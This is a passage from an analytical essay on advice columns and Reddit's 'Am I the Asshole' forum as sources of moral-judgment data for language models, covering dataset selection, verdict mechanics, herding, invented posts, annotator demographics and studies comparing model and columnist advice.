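Stoner considers King's answer generous for its time, and he explains Landers's answers by her reliance on psychiatrists and other experts who shared the clinical view of the day. That fits her earlier columns better than the one from 1976, because the American Psychiatric Association had taken homosexuality off its list of disorders in 1973. Stoner says she still did not fully support same-sex marriage shortly before her death. A columnist can also print one view and endorse another. Ferrara, in *Queer Abby*, counts Landers among the columnists who brought queer voices to millions of readers between 1960 and 1980, and Landers did print letters from gay people, even while telling them they were sick. A model would learn rather different things from the letters in her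 archive than from her replies.

Work on divorce suggests that advice columns did not move steadily toward present-day views. *Using Her Words*, a master's thesis on marriage advice, finds that columns of the 1940s judged a marriage by whether the couple was happy and allowed for divorce when it wasn't. In the 1950s they judged it by whether the couple stayed together for life. The thesis rests on only two columns, though. A self-described psychic wrote the first for a Seattle newspaper, and the second, "Can This Marriage Be Saved?" in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, drew on sessions at a counseling institute. Some of the difference between the decades may come from comparing a psychic with a counseling service that offered to save marriages.

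In *Narrative Analysis of Sexual Etiquette in Teenage Magazines*, Garner, Sterk and Adams found that what advice columns told teenage girls about sex changed very little over 20 years. The columns kept to narrow heterosexual norms and encouraged girls to put others' needs before their own. A column's date is therefore a poor guide to its content unless one also knows the publication and the subject.

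### An archive as training data

Suppose an archive holds 300 replies to parents who have just learned that a child is gay. The columnist recommends a psychiatrist in 180 of them, most of them from the column's early years, and acceptance in the other 120. A model that predicts the reply without knowing the date does best by assigning a probability of 60% to the psychiatrist and 40% to acceptance. That split reflects how many such letters the columnist chose to print in each period, not what Americans thought in 1965 or what they think now.

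Keeping the dates lets a model learn that the answer depends on the year, but someone still has to decide which year's answer a person should get. Syndication, the sale of one column to many newspapers, also distorts the data. At their peaks, Landers and Abby each ran in more than 1,200 papers. A developer who gathers old newspapers without removing near-copies will therefore count a widely reprinted letter many times, while letters the columnists rejected will hardly appear.

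When one columnist writes every reply, a long archive is a large sample of one person's opinion. Landers and Abby were twins from the same household who wrote in the same decades for the same kind of newspaper, yet they disagreed about whether gay people were ill. Stoner suggests that Abby's close friendship with a gay hairdresser influenced her. If so, the position of one of the country's most widely read advice columns depended partly on whom its author happened to know. Employers can shape a column too. *Asking Angela*, a study of Angela Macnamara's column in Ireland's *Sunday Press*, finds that Catholic teaching on sexuality strongly influenced her advice, and describes the paper as promoting a romantic notion of men's and women's roles.

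Published datasets that keep a columnist's replies seem to be rare. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (2022) introduced the main one, NYT-Ethicist, which contains 1,295 letters to The Ethicist, a New York Times column, each with a philosopher's answer. The answers usually consider a problem from several sides. The researchers used the dataset to prompt models rather than to train one. Their system gathered principles that might apply to a letter, some from the Moral Stories dataset and some from a rule-writing model trained by Forbes and colleagues, then selected among them to guide its answer. So the principles behind its philosopher-style answers came largely from rules of thumb that annotators had written for one-line prompts.

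Even specialists can lose track of which parts of a column a dataset contains. The Dear Abby portion of Social Chemistry 101 doesn't include the columnist's advice, but *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) describes it as reflecting the considerations of "the advice-seekers and the columnist".

### Models and columnists side by side

Several teams have asked readers to compare a model's advice with a columnist's. Howe, Fay and colleagues, in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), randomly chose five questions from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. They gave each question to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and removed phrases from the answers that would identify the columnist or the model. About 400 people each read one question with both answers. Most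 thought the model's answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

The model's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so readers might have preferred the model's answers only because they were longer. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, with another 400 or so people, in which GPT-4 kept to the columnist's length, and found the same result. Readers could not reliably identify the machine's answer in either survey; 54% guessed correctly in the first and 49% in the second. Yet 77% in the first and 85% in the second said they would rather have a human answer their own question.

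Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made a stricter comparison. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, all published after GPT-4's release, so the printed answers could not have been in its training data. Howe and colleagues could not rule this out, because some of their questions dated from 2019. Meincke and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one reply by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, so that its style would resemble his.

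In a pilot, readers who rated single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale scored the two sources about a tenth of a point apart, a difference well within chance. Readers who saw both replies chose the model's 57% of the time. Most of that preference came from members of the general public, who chose the model's reply 59.6% of the time. A panel of clergy and academics chose it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference for either source.

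The main study had 642 participants. Those who saw only the dilemmas wanted an AI's advice in 27.4% of cases. Others read both replies with the sources named, and chose the AI's in 46.8%. When the researchers hid the sources, the share rose to 53.7%. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the first increase is hard to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which text was more useful. The second comparison doesn't have this problem, and suggests that naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

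In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read the AI's advice favored the AI less than participants who had read no advice. In these milder problems, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while the model had been more abstract. The researchers noticed this only afterward, but it suggests that readers of a low-stakes question want a clear answer more than balance.

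Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a stronger result for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the study used 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of those dilemmas may have been published before GPT-4o's training data ended, in which case the model could have learned from Appiah's answers.

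All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. But a newer model doesn't solve the harder problem of what the ratings measure. Howe and colleagues asked whether an answer was balanced, complete and empathetic, which are qualities of a certain kind of advice writing. Abby's "You could move" would do badly on all three, though many people now would say that she was right. Dillion and colleagues did ask about correctness, but raters can check an answer only against their own opinions, so a high score describes those opinions.

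Researchers have had the same dispute over moral reasoning outside advice columns. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants, too, judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. Giving a model one example reply may bring its style closer to Appiah's without making its prose equal to his.

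Separating the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prose would take a crossed design, like the one that separates the facts of an AITA post from its telling. For each dilemma, a researcher would need Appiah's recommendation and the model's, each written in both Appiah's prose and the model's. If ratings followed the prose regardless of the recommendation, they would be measuring command of the genre. The existing studies can't rule that out, and their clearest finding, that readers could not tell GPT-4's replies from a columnist's, is also about the genre.

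## How Am I the Asshole selects conflicts and reaches a verdict

On AITA, volunteer moderators remove posts that break the rules, and readers' votes decide which of the remaining posts and comments most people see. Moderators and voters therefore influence which conflicts researchers collect and what verdicts those conflicts receive. Unlike an advice column, AITA has no columnist who chooses the conflicts or editor who shortens them.

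### From submission to verdict

Suppose the nurse with the early-morning blender decides to post. Her title must begin with "AITA" or "WIBTA", according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022). She should describe a recent, non-violent conflict and give both sides. Her post can be up to 3,000 characters, or roughly 550 words, according to Gordon's *How 'Am I the Asshole?' became the internet's most profound query*. Gordon counts twelve rules, of which the first is "Be civil" and the third is "Accept your judgment". Gordon reports that 18 volunteers review about 850 threads a day alongside their jobs, or about 47 each.

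If the post stays up, readers reply. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) reports that a comment replying directly to the post must begin with a verdict code and give a reason. Other readers vote each comment up or down, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the code from the highest-scoring comment as the official verdict.

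Accounts differ on how the verdict is decided. Reagle, whose description is more recent, also gives 18 hours but writes that the bot "tallies the comments". Nguyen and colleagues say that the top comment decides, as do Botzer and colleagues. The forum's reward system fits their version, since the top comment's writer gets a point.

The two methods can produce different verdicts. Suppose three commenters clear the nurse with NTA, and their comments score 400, 300 and 200. A fourth commenter writes YTA, and that comment scores 450. The official verdict is YTA, even though three of the four comments say NTA and their combined score is twice as high.

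Commenters earn joke ranks as they collect points, from "Partassipant" at one point to "Galasstic Overlord" at 1,500. A commenter who wants points does best by quickly guessing what other readers will approve of, which can differ from the commenter's honest opinion.

Threads keep changing after the bot assigns a verdict. In *AITA for making this*, O'Brien released a dataset of AITA posts and looked for the words that best separated narrators judged at fault from the rest. "Edit" was among the top five, even though O'Brien had tried to remove edits that revealed the verdict. This is probably because narrators go back and amend their posts after being judged at fault.

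### What the rules keep out

As the forum grew, its moderators banned whole subjects. Reagle lists romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, and Nguyen and colleagues also note bans on reproductive autonomy and on conflicts with large social groups. A narrator can ask about a sister who won't share the cost of a gift, but not about an abortion or a conflict with vegans as a group. Dear Abby's readers, by contrast, wrote to her about sex and illness for decades. A good score on AITA posts therefore doesn't show that a model handles the banned subjects well. Because the bans came gradually, archives that reach back to 2013 may contain posts that moderators would remove today.

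Some conflicts are too slight for AITA. Its founder, Marc Beaulac, started a second forum in 2019, r/AmItheButtface, which takes these as well as stories about hookups and breakups. Posts from offshoots like this one may reach a model through pretraining, but a dataset built from AITA alone won't include them. Someone who knows they did something terrible also has little reason to ask for a verdict, and *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the forum may miss acts that are extreme or clearly wrong.

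Researchers then filter the posts further. O'Brien started with about 355,000 posts and kept the roughly 111,000 that had a score of at least 3. O'Brien then removed posts with missing text or joke verdicts such as "the pizza is the asshole", which left about 63,000, or 18% of the original number. Missing text was "surprisingly common". Presumably moderators removed some of it and narrators removed the rest, and narrators have more reason to delete a post when the verdict goes against them.

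A minimum score may also favor innocent narrators. On ten other Reddit forums, Botzer and colleagues used a classifier to label the top reply to each post, and found that posts scored higher when that reply was favorable to the poster. A minimum number of comments would probably do the opposite on AITA, because in the data of Nguyen and colleagues YTA posts averaged 108 comments and NTA posts 79. Researchers who use a minimum score to select better posts could therefore end up with quite a different share of guilty narrators than those who use a minimum number of comments.

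### The conflicts that remain

Nguyen and colleagues collected 108,307 threads from June 2013 to April 2020. To sort them by topic, they used a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, and it produced 70 clusters of posts. Human reviewers named, merged or discarded the clusters until 47 topics remained, covering 94% of the posts. The two largest topics are communication and relationships. Most posts combine at least two topics, such as family and money, and the share of narrators at fault varies with the pair.

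Many of the topics are not obviously moral, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the line between moral rules and conventions is less sharp than some philosophers and psychologists have supposed. The forum is weak evidence for this view, though it may be right. Commenters are asked about blame in every case, whether the narrator broke a promise or wore the wrong dress to a wedding. We can't tell from a YTA verdict whether they think the rule would still hold if everyone agreed to drop it, which is what Turiel asked his subjects.

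Yudkin and colleagues classified posts by what the narrator may have done wrong, rather than by topic. They listed 29 types of conflict, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a classifier to label a full set of 369,161. A post can belong to several types. They then calculated the share of commenters' judgments that went against the narrator, counting both YTA and ESH and excluding posts in which someone else had committed the act.

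| Type of conflict | What the narrator may have done | Share of posts | Judgments against the narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | done something a partner, relative or friend disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Relational omission | not done what such a person wanted or expected | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private emotion | felt something wrong or excessive that others don't know about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
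| Judgmentalness | passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Commenters judged cheating in a situation that calls for cooperation or trust most harshly, but even there the average judgment, 45.3%, favored the narrator. Relational omissions are common but draw the least blame, and Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people worry too much about setting boundaries. Another possible explanation is that someone who refused a request can easily make it sound unreasonable.

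A separate analysis of the posts' wording found that 21% concerned family, 8.4% the office and 4.2% weddings. Weddings presumably take up less than 4.2% of most people's lives.

To check whether these conflicts are peculiar to Reddit, Yudkin and colleagues recruited a census-matched sample of 510 Americans online. Each described an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong, and other participants judged the stories. Across the 29 types, frequency on AITA correlated with frequency in this sample at 0.73, and negative judgments correlated at 0.68. The most common type was unintended harm in the sample and relational transgression on AITA. That may be because AITA posts must involve a conflict with someone who objects, which rules out private regrets.

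These correlations are strong, but they only show that blame varies across the types in a similar way in both groups. If AITA commenters blamed narrators exactly half as often as other Americans did for every type, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The study therefore supports using the forum to learn which kinds of conduct people condemn more than others, but it can't show whether the forum is too lenient overall. The people who judged the 510 stories also heard only the worried person's account.

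### One witness

"There's no question that people are self-serving," the psychologist Peter Ditto says in VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*, but he finds it more interesting that narrators seem to persuade so many readers. He explains this by the actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to explain one's own behavior by circumstances and other people's by their character. If you push past a stranger on the subway, you put it down to being late, but you think a stranger who pushes past you is rude. An AITA post gives readers the circumstances that normally only the actor knows, so they judge the act more as the actor does.

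On this account, a narrator can win sympathy without lying or exaggerating. The nurse knows that her shift starts at six and that she slept badly. If she doesn't know that her roommate is recovering from an illness, she can't put it in the post, however fair she tries to be. Readers will then see the nurse's difficult situation but only the roommate's complaints. Removing every dishonest post from a dataset would not correct this imbalance.

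VICE also gives real examples of shocking titles on posts whose stories excuse the narrator. One narrator asked about spraying the neighborhood kids with a garden hose, another about deliberately stopping a classmate from winning an award, and both got NTA. VICE selected these examples without counting how common such posts are. Narrators may choose alarming titles to attract readers when they have a good excuse and milder titles when they don't, in which case a damning title would be evidence that the narrator did nothing wrong.

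Posts judged NTA are also slightly longer than those judged YTA, averaging 401 words compared with 371 in the data of Nguyen and colleagues. The extra words could be excuses, although someone who has put up with a lot may have more to tell.

Some readers recognize that narrators slant their accounts. One respondent to VICE's survey of the forum enjoyed watching them "try to bend a story" in their own favor. But few readers use INFO to ask for missing details. In a sample from Scruples, INFO made up only 2.1% of the verdicts that Lourie and colleagues extracted, and their search missed too few INFO comments to make it common.

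### How often the narrator wins

In the same sample, 54.4% of the judgments are NTA and 29.8% are YTA. Another 8.9% blame nobody and 4.8% blame everyone, so about 35% find the narrator at least partly at fault.

Other collections also lean toward NTA. Botzer and colleagues' counts for threads with at least 50 comments work out to 57% NTA and 30% YTA. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA was the official verdict on 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019. The forum's bot recorded 72% NTA and 16% YTA from November 2022 to April 2023. NTA's share may have grown, but these collections also differ in how they were filtered. A program that answered NTA to every post in the most recent collection would be right 72% of the time, so a model's accuracy on such posts means little until one compares it with that score.

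What a model learns from the forum's tilt toward NTA depends on why the tilt exists. If narrators get NTA because they leave out the other side, a model that copies the forum learns to accept the narrator's account. The forum may instead attract people who behaved well but doubt themselves. O'Brien, for example, found that posts mentioning a wife or girlfriend were somewhat more likely to get YTA, and guessed that women with male partners may question themselves more when they act assertively. If the forum does attract self-doubters, NTA is often the correct verdict there, but a model may give the same verdict to people who don't doubt themselves at all.

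To separate these causes, researchers would need the other party's account. Suppose the roommate also posted, and a different group of readers judged her NTA too. An NTA verdict means the other person is at fault, so the two verdicts would contradict each other, and the difference would have to come from who told the story and what she included. If readers sided with the nurse in both versions, she was probably in the right. Ordinary AITA threads don't allow this comparison because the other party rarely posts.

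### How early votes can steer later ones

Readers who arrive late can often see what earlier readers thought. Botzer and colleagues warn that Reddit votes are prone to path dependency, meaning the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. When a site shows high-scoring comments first, a comment with a few early upvotes gets more readers and so more chances to collect others. People may also defer to a verdict that looks popular, or see no point in posting a different one.

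A simple model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how large this effect could be. An NTA comment and a YTA comment start with one vote each. Every new voter ignores the story and picks a comment with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. In the long run, the NTA comment's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. So half the time, one comment ends up with more than three-quarters of the votes, which a reader would take for broad agreement. If the NTA comment starts with three votes and the YTA comment with one, the NTA comment finishes ahead 87.5% of the time. Real voters do read the story, so the effect on AITA must be weaker.

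How much weaker is unclear. In the bot's records for November 2022 to April 2023, the eventual top comment appeared, on average, 14.5 minutes after the post. The bot sets the verdict after 18 hours, so the deciding comment typically has nearly the whole period to gather votes. Herding would produce this pattern, but so would independent readers, since an early comment is visible for longer. The quickest commenters may also be the most practiced.

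To measure herding properly, researchers would need to give an upvote to some new comments at random and check whether those comments finished on top more often than the rest. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AITA, and Botzer and colleagues mention the risk without measuring it. A forum can reduce the problem by hiding scores and shuffling comments while a thread is new.

Herding can also affect datasets that ignore upvotes. Scruples counts only direct replies to a post, but people may read the top comments before replying. If they move toward the leading verdict, the label distribution will be more one-sided than their opinions were before they opened the thread.

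### Invented and machine-written posts

The moderators told Gordon that the number of fake stories was "probably more than we'd all hope for". They remove a story only if they think it is fake "beyond a reasonable doubt", and they ask whether the behavior is too bizarre or too idiotic to believe, so a dull, plausible invention would pass. They also advised readers who want relatable posts to sort by newest, because the front page tends to fill up with "get out your popcorn" stories. A dataset that keeps only high-scoring posts will therefore contain a larger share of the dramatic stories that people have the most reason to invent.

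People who invent stories for Reddit also have an audience outside it. Reagle describes podcasts and video channels that retell Reddit posts, including a TikTok channel that uses a synthetic voice and has 3.5 million followers, and tutorials that teach people how to make their own.

Language models have made such stories much easier to produce. Datomancer's *How much of Reddit is just AI slop* (2025), a post on a personal blog, estimated that 23% of AITA posts were "(potentially) written by AI". This estimate depends heavily on how often the detection method wrongly flags human writing. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it flags 23% of all posts, about 19% are actually machine-written. If it wrongly flagged 20% of human posts instead, the share would be only 5%. Running the same detector on AITA posts from 2018, when hardly anyone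 could have used a model to write one, would show how often it wrongly flags human posts in this forum's rather formulaic style.

Tech Brew wrote in July 2026 that no reliable estimate exists of how much of Reddit is AI-written. Reddit had just revealed that it uses language models to catch around 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, but that figure covers the whole site and counts spam whether or not AI wrote it, so it can't be used to estimate how much of AITA is AI-written. Reddit has no general policy on AI-written content, though many of its forums ban it or require people to disclose it. Such rules are hard to enforce, and *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) found that Reddit moderators relied on slow and inaccurate ways of spotting machine-written text.

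A machine-written post may still describe a real conflict. If the nurse types out what happened and asks a chatbot to tidy it up, the facts still come from her, though most of the storytelling comes from the model. If she asks for a roommate story that will get a lot of comments, the model supplies the facts too. A model asked for a typical AITA post will probably follow the genre's conventions, including the shocking title and the excuse, more closely than most people do. Enough of these posts would strengthen the link between how a story is told and the verdict it gets.

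The full title of Scruples includes the phrase "32,000 Real-life Anecdotes", but "real-life" can only mean that someone presented the story as real. Stories that people made up are a serious concern because automatic filters can't recognize a lie. Machine-written stories are unlikely, since the posts are older than the chatbots that could have written them.

Invented posts are less of a problem for the verdicts than for the conflicts. Commenters who believed an invented story still judged it by their own norms, and ETHICS also uses short scenarios that annotators made up. But invented posts weaken any claim about which conflicts people actually have, including the frequencies that Yudkin and colleagues report.

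Newer posts are less likely to have been in a model's training data but more likely to have been written by a model. This tradeoff applies to the early-2025 posts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

Machine-written comments would do more damage than machine-written posts, because each comment in a dataset counts as a person's judgment. If threads in a new dataset were as short as the typical one in Scruples, two automated comments would make up a quarter of a thread's label distribution, and a model trained on that data would learn partly from the output of earlier models.

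## Who the judges are, by age, politics, country and language

An AITA verdict and a Social Chemistry 101 rule of thumb are both descriptive judgments, so their meaning depends on whose opinions went into them. AITA's judges are mostly anonymous, and Social Chemistry 101 describes its annotators only in percentages. We still have enough evidence to describe both groups roughly and to ask whether other people would have judged differently.

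### The forum's readers and its commenters

In August 2019, VICE surveyed AITA's users with help from the moderators. More than 15,000 people responded, about 1.5% of the forum's users at the time. Of the respondents, 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe, and over 80% were white. 77% were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older. VICE notes for comparison that the average American Catholic priest is 63. Just under 70% of respondents had never married, though many disputes on the forum involve marriages.

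About three-quarters of the respondents placed themselves on the left. 83% called themselves at least slightly liberal on social issues, and 60% did on economic issues. More than a quarter had grown up Catholic, but only 4.1% still considered themselves Catholic. About two-thirds were atheist or agnostic.

Respondents also took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In earlier research using it, liberals cared mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives gave weight to all five. AITA's users fit the liberal pattern, scoring highest on harm and fairness and lowest on purity. An error left three of the 30 questions out of the survey, so the scores are slightly less precise than usual.

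This could well affect verdicts. Suppose a narrator skips her grandfather's memorial service because her relatives always upset her. A reader who cares mostly about harm may say NTA, and one who also values loyalty and authority may say YTA. But the survey's respondents didn't judge any posts, so their answers can't show how often such differences change the verdict.

The survey was voluntary, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. VICE points out that women are often more likely than men to complete surveys, which might explain why 63% of respondents were female. Marc Beaulac, the forum's founder, suspected that the angry teenage boys he deals with as a moderator had mostly ignored it. Across Reddit as a whole, by contrast, 63.2% of users are men, according to De Candia's (2021) master's thesis about AITA, *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online*.

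A more serious problem is that most respondents don't write verdicts. Just over half had never posted or commented on AITA, and 3.6%, or roughly 540 people, commented frequently. These frequent commenters may also think differently from the rest. Respondents who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say that they enjoyed passing judgment in public. Daniel Relihan, who analyzed the results for VICE, cautions that this is a simple correlation that doesn't account for other differences between the groups.

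The survey may therefore describe the judges behind ETHICS, which counts upvotes, better than those behind Scruples, which counts comments.

Newer figures come from the ages and genders that many narrators put in brackets. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, extracted these details from posts up to 2022 and found 105,376 users who gave both consistently. About 69% of these users were women, and the median year of birth was 1998.

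To study commenters, Hou and colleagues looked for comments that these users had left on other people's posts. Their final sample has 126,716 comments by 18,111 adults. Women wrote 81% of the comments, the median commenter was 26, and about a tenth of the comments came from people aged 38 or older.

These numbers describe commenters more directly than the survey does, but they leave out anyone who never posted a story. Of the 2.4 million users in the original data, 1.7 million had only commented, so their age and gender are unknown. The 81% may partly reflect who likes to tell stories about themselves. Hou and colleagues also dropped anyone with more than 100 comments to study ordinary users, while a dataset like Scruples has no such limit. Their data don't cover race, country or politics, so the 2019 survey is still the main evidence on those.

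### The annotators of Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues relied on 137 annotators, who wrote an average of more than 2,100 of the 292,000 rules each. They were older than AITA's users and more evenly split by gender, but at least as white and even more American.

| | AITA survey | AITA users who gave age and gender | Social Chemistry 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | over 15,000 | 105,376 | 137 |
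| Women | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| White | over 80% | unknown | 89% |
| Age | 77% aged 18–34 | median birth year 1998 | 27% aged 21–29, 39% aged 30–39 |
| Country | 68% in North America | unknown | 94% had spent ten or more years in the US |

About ten of the annotators (7%) were Black. About 44% had a bachelor's degree, 63% had no children, and nearly all called themselves middle class or working class.

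Forbes and colleagues had 50 annotators label each of 400 rules to see whether such characteristics affected the labels. They ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The coefficients below show how much an answer changes when a characteristic increases by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the annotators differ on it. A dash means the regression found no significant effect.

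| Characteristic | How many people agree with the judgment of the action | How many people agree with the rule | How good or bad the action is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.104 | 0.070 | – |
| Living in a more urban area | 0.085 | 0.065 | – |
| Larger household | 0.080 | 0.059 | – |
| Living in a more Democratic state | 0.075 | 0.052 | – |
| More education | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The clearest effects are on annotators' estimates of how many people would agree. Women and city dwellers expected more agreement than men and rural residents did, but the differences are small. If the answers kept their original five-step scale, women's estimates were about a fifth of a step higher than men's.

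The politics row is a weak measure of any annotator's own politics, because Forbes and colleagues scored the state where each person lived by how it had voted in the last four national elections. A conservative in California therefore counts as strongly Democratic. Asking annotators directly about their politics might have shown a larger effect.

The last column is harder to interpret. The paper's table lists education as the only characteristic that affected how good or bad annotators rated an action. The text adds that women and younger people gave more favorable ratings, but the table marks both effects as not significant. The effects are small either way.

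Differences in the ratings would probably be small even if the annotators disagreed a great deal about morality, because they were rating the judgment expressed in the rule, not their own. Two annotators who disagree about whether it is rude to leave a party early would both mark "It's rude to leave a party early" as a negative judgment. The ratings mostly measure whether people read the rule the same way.

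A pool this uniform can also hide differences that are much larger. Let *d* be the gap between the average answers of two groups and *p* the smaller group's share of the pool. In a regression of this kind, with no other characteristics involved, the coefficient is

*β* = *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose people who have spent less than ten years in the US rate an action one step lower than everyone else. If they make up half of the pool, the coefficient is 0.5. At 6%, their share in Social Chemistry 101, it falls to 0.24, although the gap between the two groups is the same. In a pool of 100 people, the margin of error on that gap is also about twice as wide with a 6–94 split as with an even one. At a 6% share, the newcomers would lower the pool's average rating by only 0.06 of a step.

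The regression can't estimate anything for people outside the annotator pool. It also has no row for race, perhaps because so few annotators were nonwhite.

Training and vetting may have made the annotators more alike. Candidates took a paid test on the guidelines, and reviewers read samples of their rules before letting them into the main group. The reviewers were checking whether people followed instructions, but they might have mistaken a rule for an error because it reflected a background unfamiliar to them.

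### Whose answers the datasets and models match

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* compared models with annotators on the same 400 rules. The dataset's creators provided the age, income and other details of the 100 people who had labeled those rules. The researchers then asked 11 language models how many people would probably agree with each rule.

To measure how close a model came to a group, they numbered the five possible answers from 0 to 4. For each rule, the distance is the difference between the model's answer and the group's most common answer:

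distance = |most common answer in the group − model's answer|.

They averaged this over all the rules. Nine of the 11 models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but three, including GPT-4o, came closest to those earning under $30,000. About half the models were closer to men and the rest to women. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children.

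The age result is more convincing than those for marital status and parenthood, because people in their thirties were the largest age group among the dataset's annotators, yet most models matched a younger group. Unmarried and childless people, however, were in the majority, and a larger group could be easier to match because its most common answer is more stable. The rankings also show only the closest group, so we can't tell a narrow lead from a wide one.

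The human annotators hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.032 for the humans and between 0.109 and 0.155 for the models, depending on the prompt. If individuals' guesses about public opinion vary this much, replacing a few people in a small group could change its most common answer.

Prompt wording also affected the results. On rules from AITA titles, the average distance between one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the annotators rose from 0.81 to 2.45 when the prompt described the answer options. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Because the question is about how many people agree, a model could match young annotators here while making quite different moral judgments.

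Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked well beyond the US in *NLPositionality*. They put 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101 on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves, and 612 people rated how acceptable each action was. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels, Delphi's answers and GPT-4's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

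| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings collected | Social Chemistry 101 | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
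| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset best matches young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. The correlation was 0.73 for white participants and 0.61 for Black participants. It was 0.74 for people with a college education and 0.56 for those who had not reached high school. The correlation was also high for Confucian countries, at 0.75, so the dataset doesn't simply match the West better than everywhere else.

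Some of the gap between countries probably comes from sample size. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation and Latin America about one, so the Latin American "average" is often a single person's opinion. One person's ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. Even if Latin Americans held the same mix of opinions as people in English-speaking countries, a correlation of 0.76 with 28 raters would drop to about 0.55 with one, by a standard correction for noise. The correlation for African and Islamic countries is almost exactly 0.55, and Latin America's is somewhat lower.

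The difference by native language is more robust. Native English speakers' ratings correlated with the dataset at 0.76 and other participants' at 0.62. Non-native speakers supplied about seven ratings per situation, so the same correction would lower 0.76 only to about 0.70. The remaining gap could come from different norms or from reading the situations in a second language. It may also understate how far the dataset's judgments are from those of most people in the world, since the volunteers presumably had the English and internet access needed to take part.

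For example, men on average rated "Telling a woman what to do" as roughly okay, while women rated it as bad. Christians thought going to church to practice your religion was good, while people with no religion thought it was merely okay.

### How the narrator's gender and age affect the verdict

The characteristics of the person being judged may also affect the verdict, though the studies appear to contradict each other on this.

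De Candia used posts from 2014 to 2019 and found that the forum judged men more harshly than women, and narrators aged 21 or over more harshly than younger ones. Botzer and colleagues found a similar gender difference when they applied their classifier to replies on two other Reddit forums. On r/relationship_advice, 33% of judgments of men were unfavorable, compared with 27% for women. On r/relationships, the figures were 35% and 27%. They describe these associations as small.

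*Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) starts from the same pattern. In 33,421 AITA posts whose narrators gave their age and gender, the odds of a verdict against the narrator were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. That works out to verdicts against roughly 31% of men and 17% of women.

Such a gap could arise because commenters judge the same conduct more harshly in a man, or because men post about worse conduct. In an invented example, commenters blame 50% of narrators who yelled at someone and 10% of those who only refused a favor, regardless of gender. If half of the men's posts and a fifth of the women's are about yelling, and the rest are about refusing favors, commenters blame 30% of the men and 18% of the women. Gender then predicts the verdict even though no commenter treats men and women differently.

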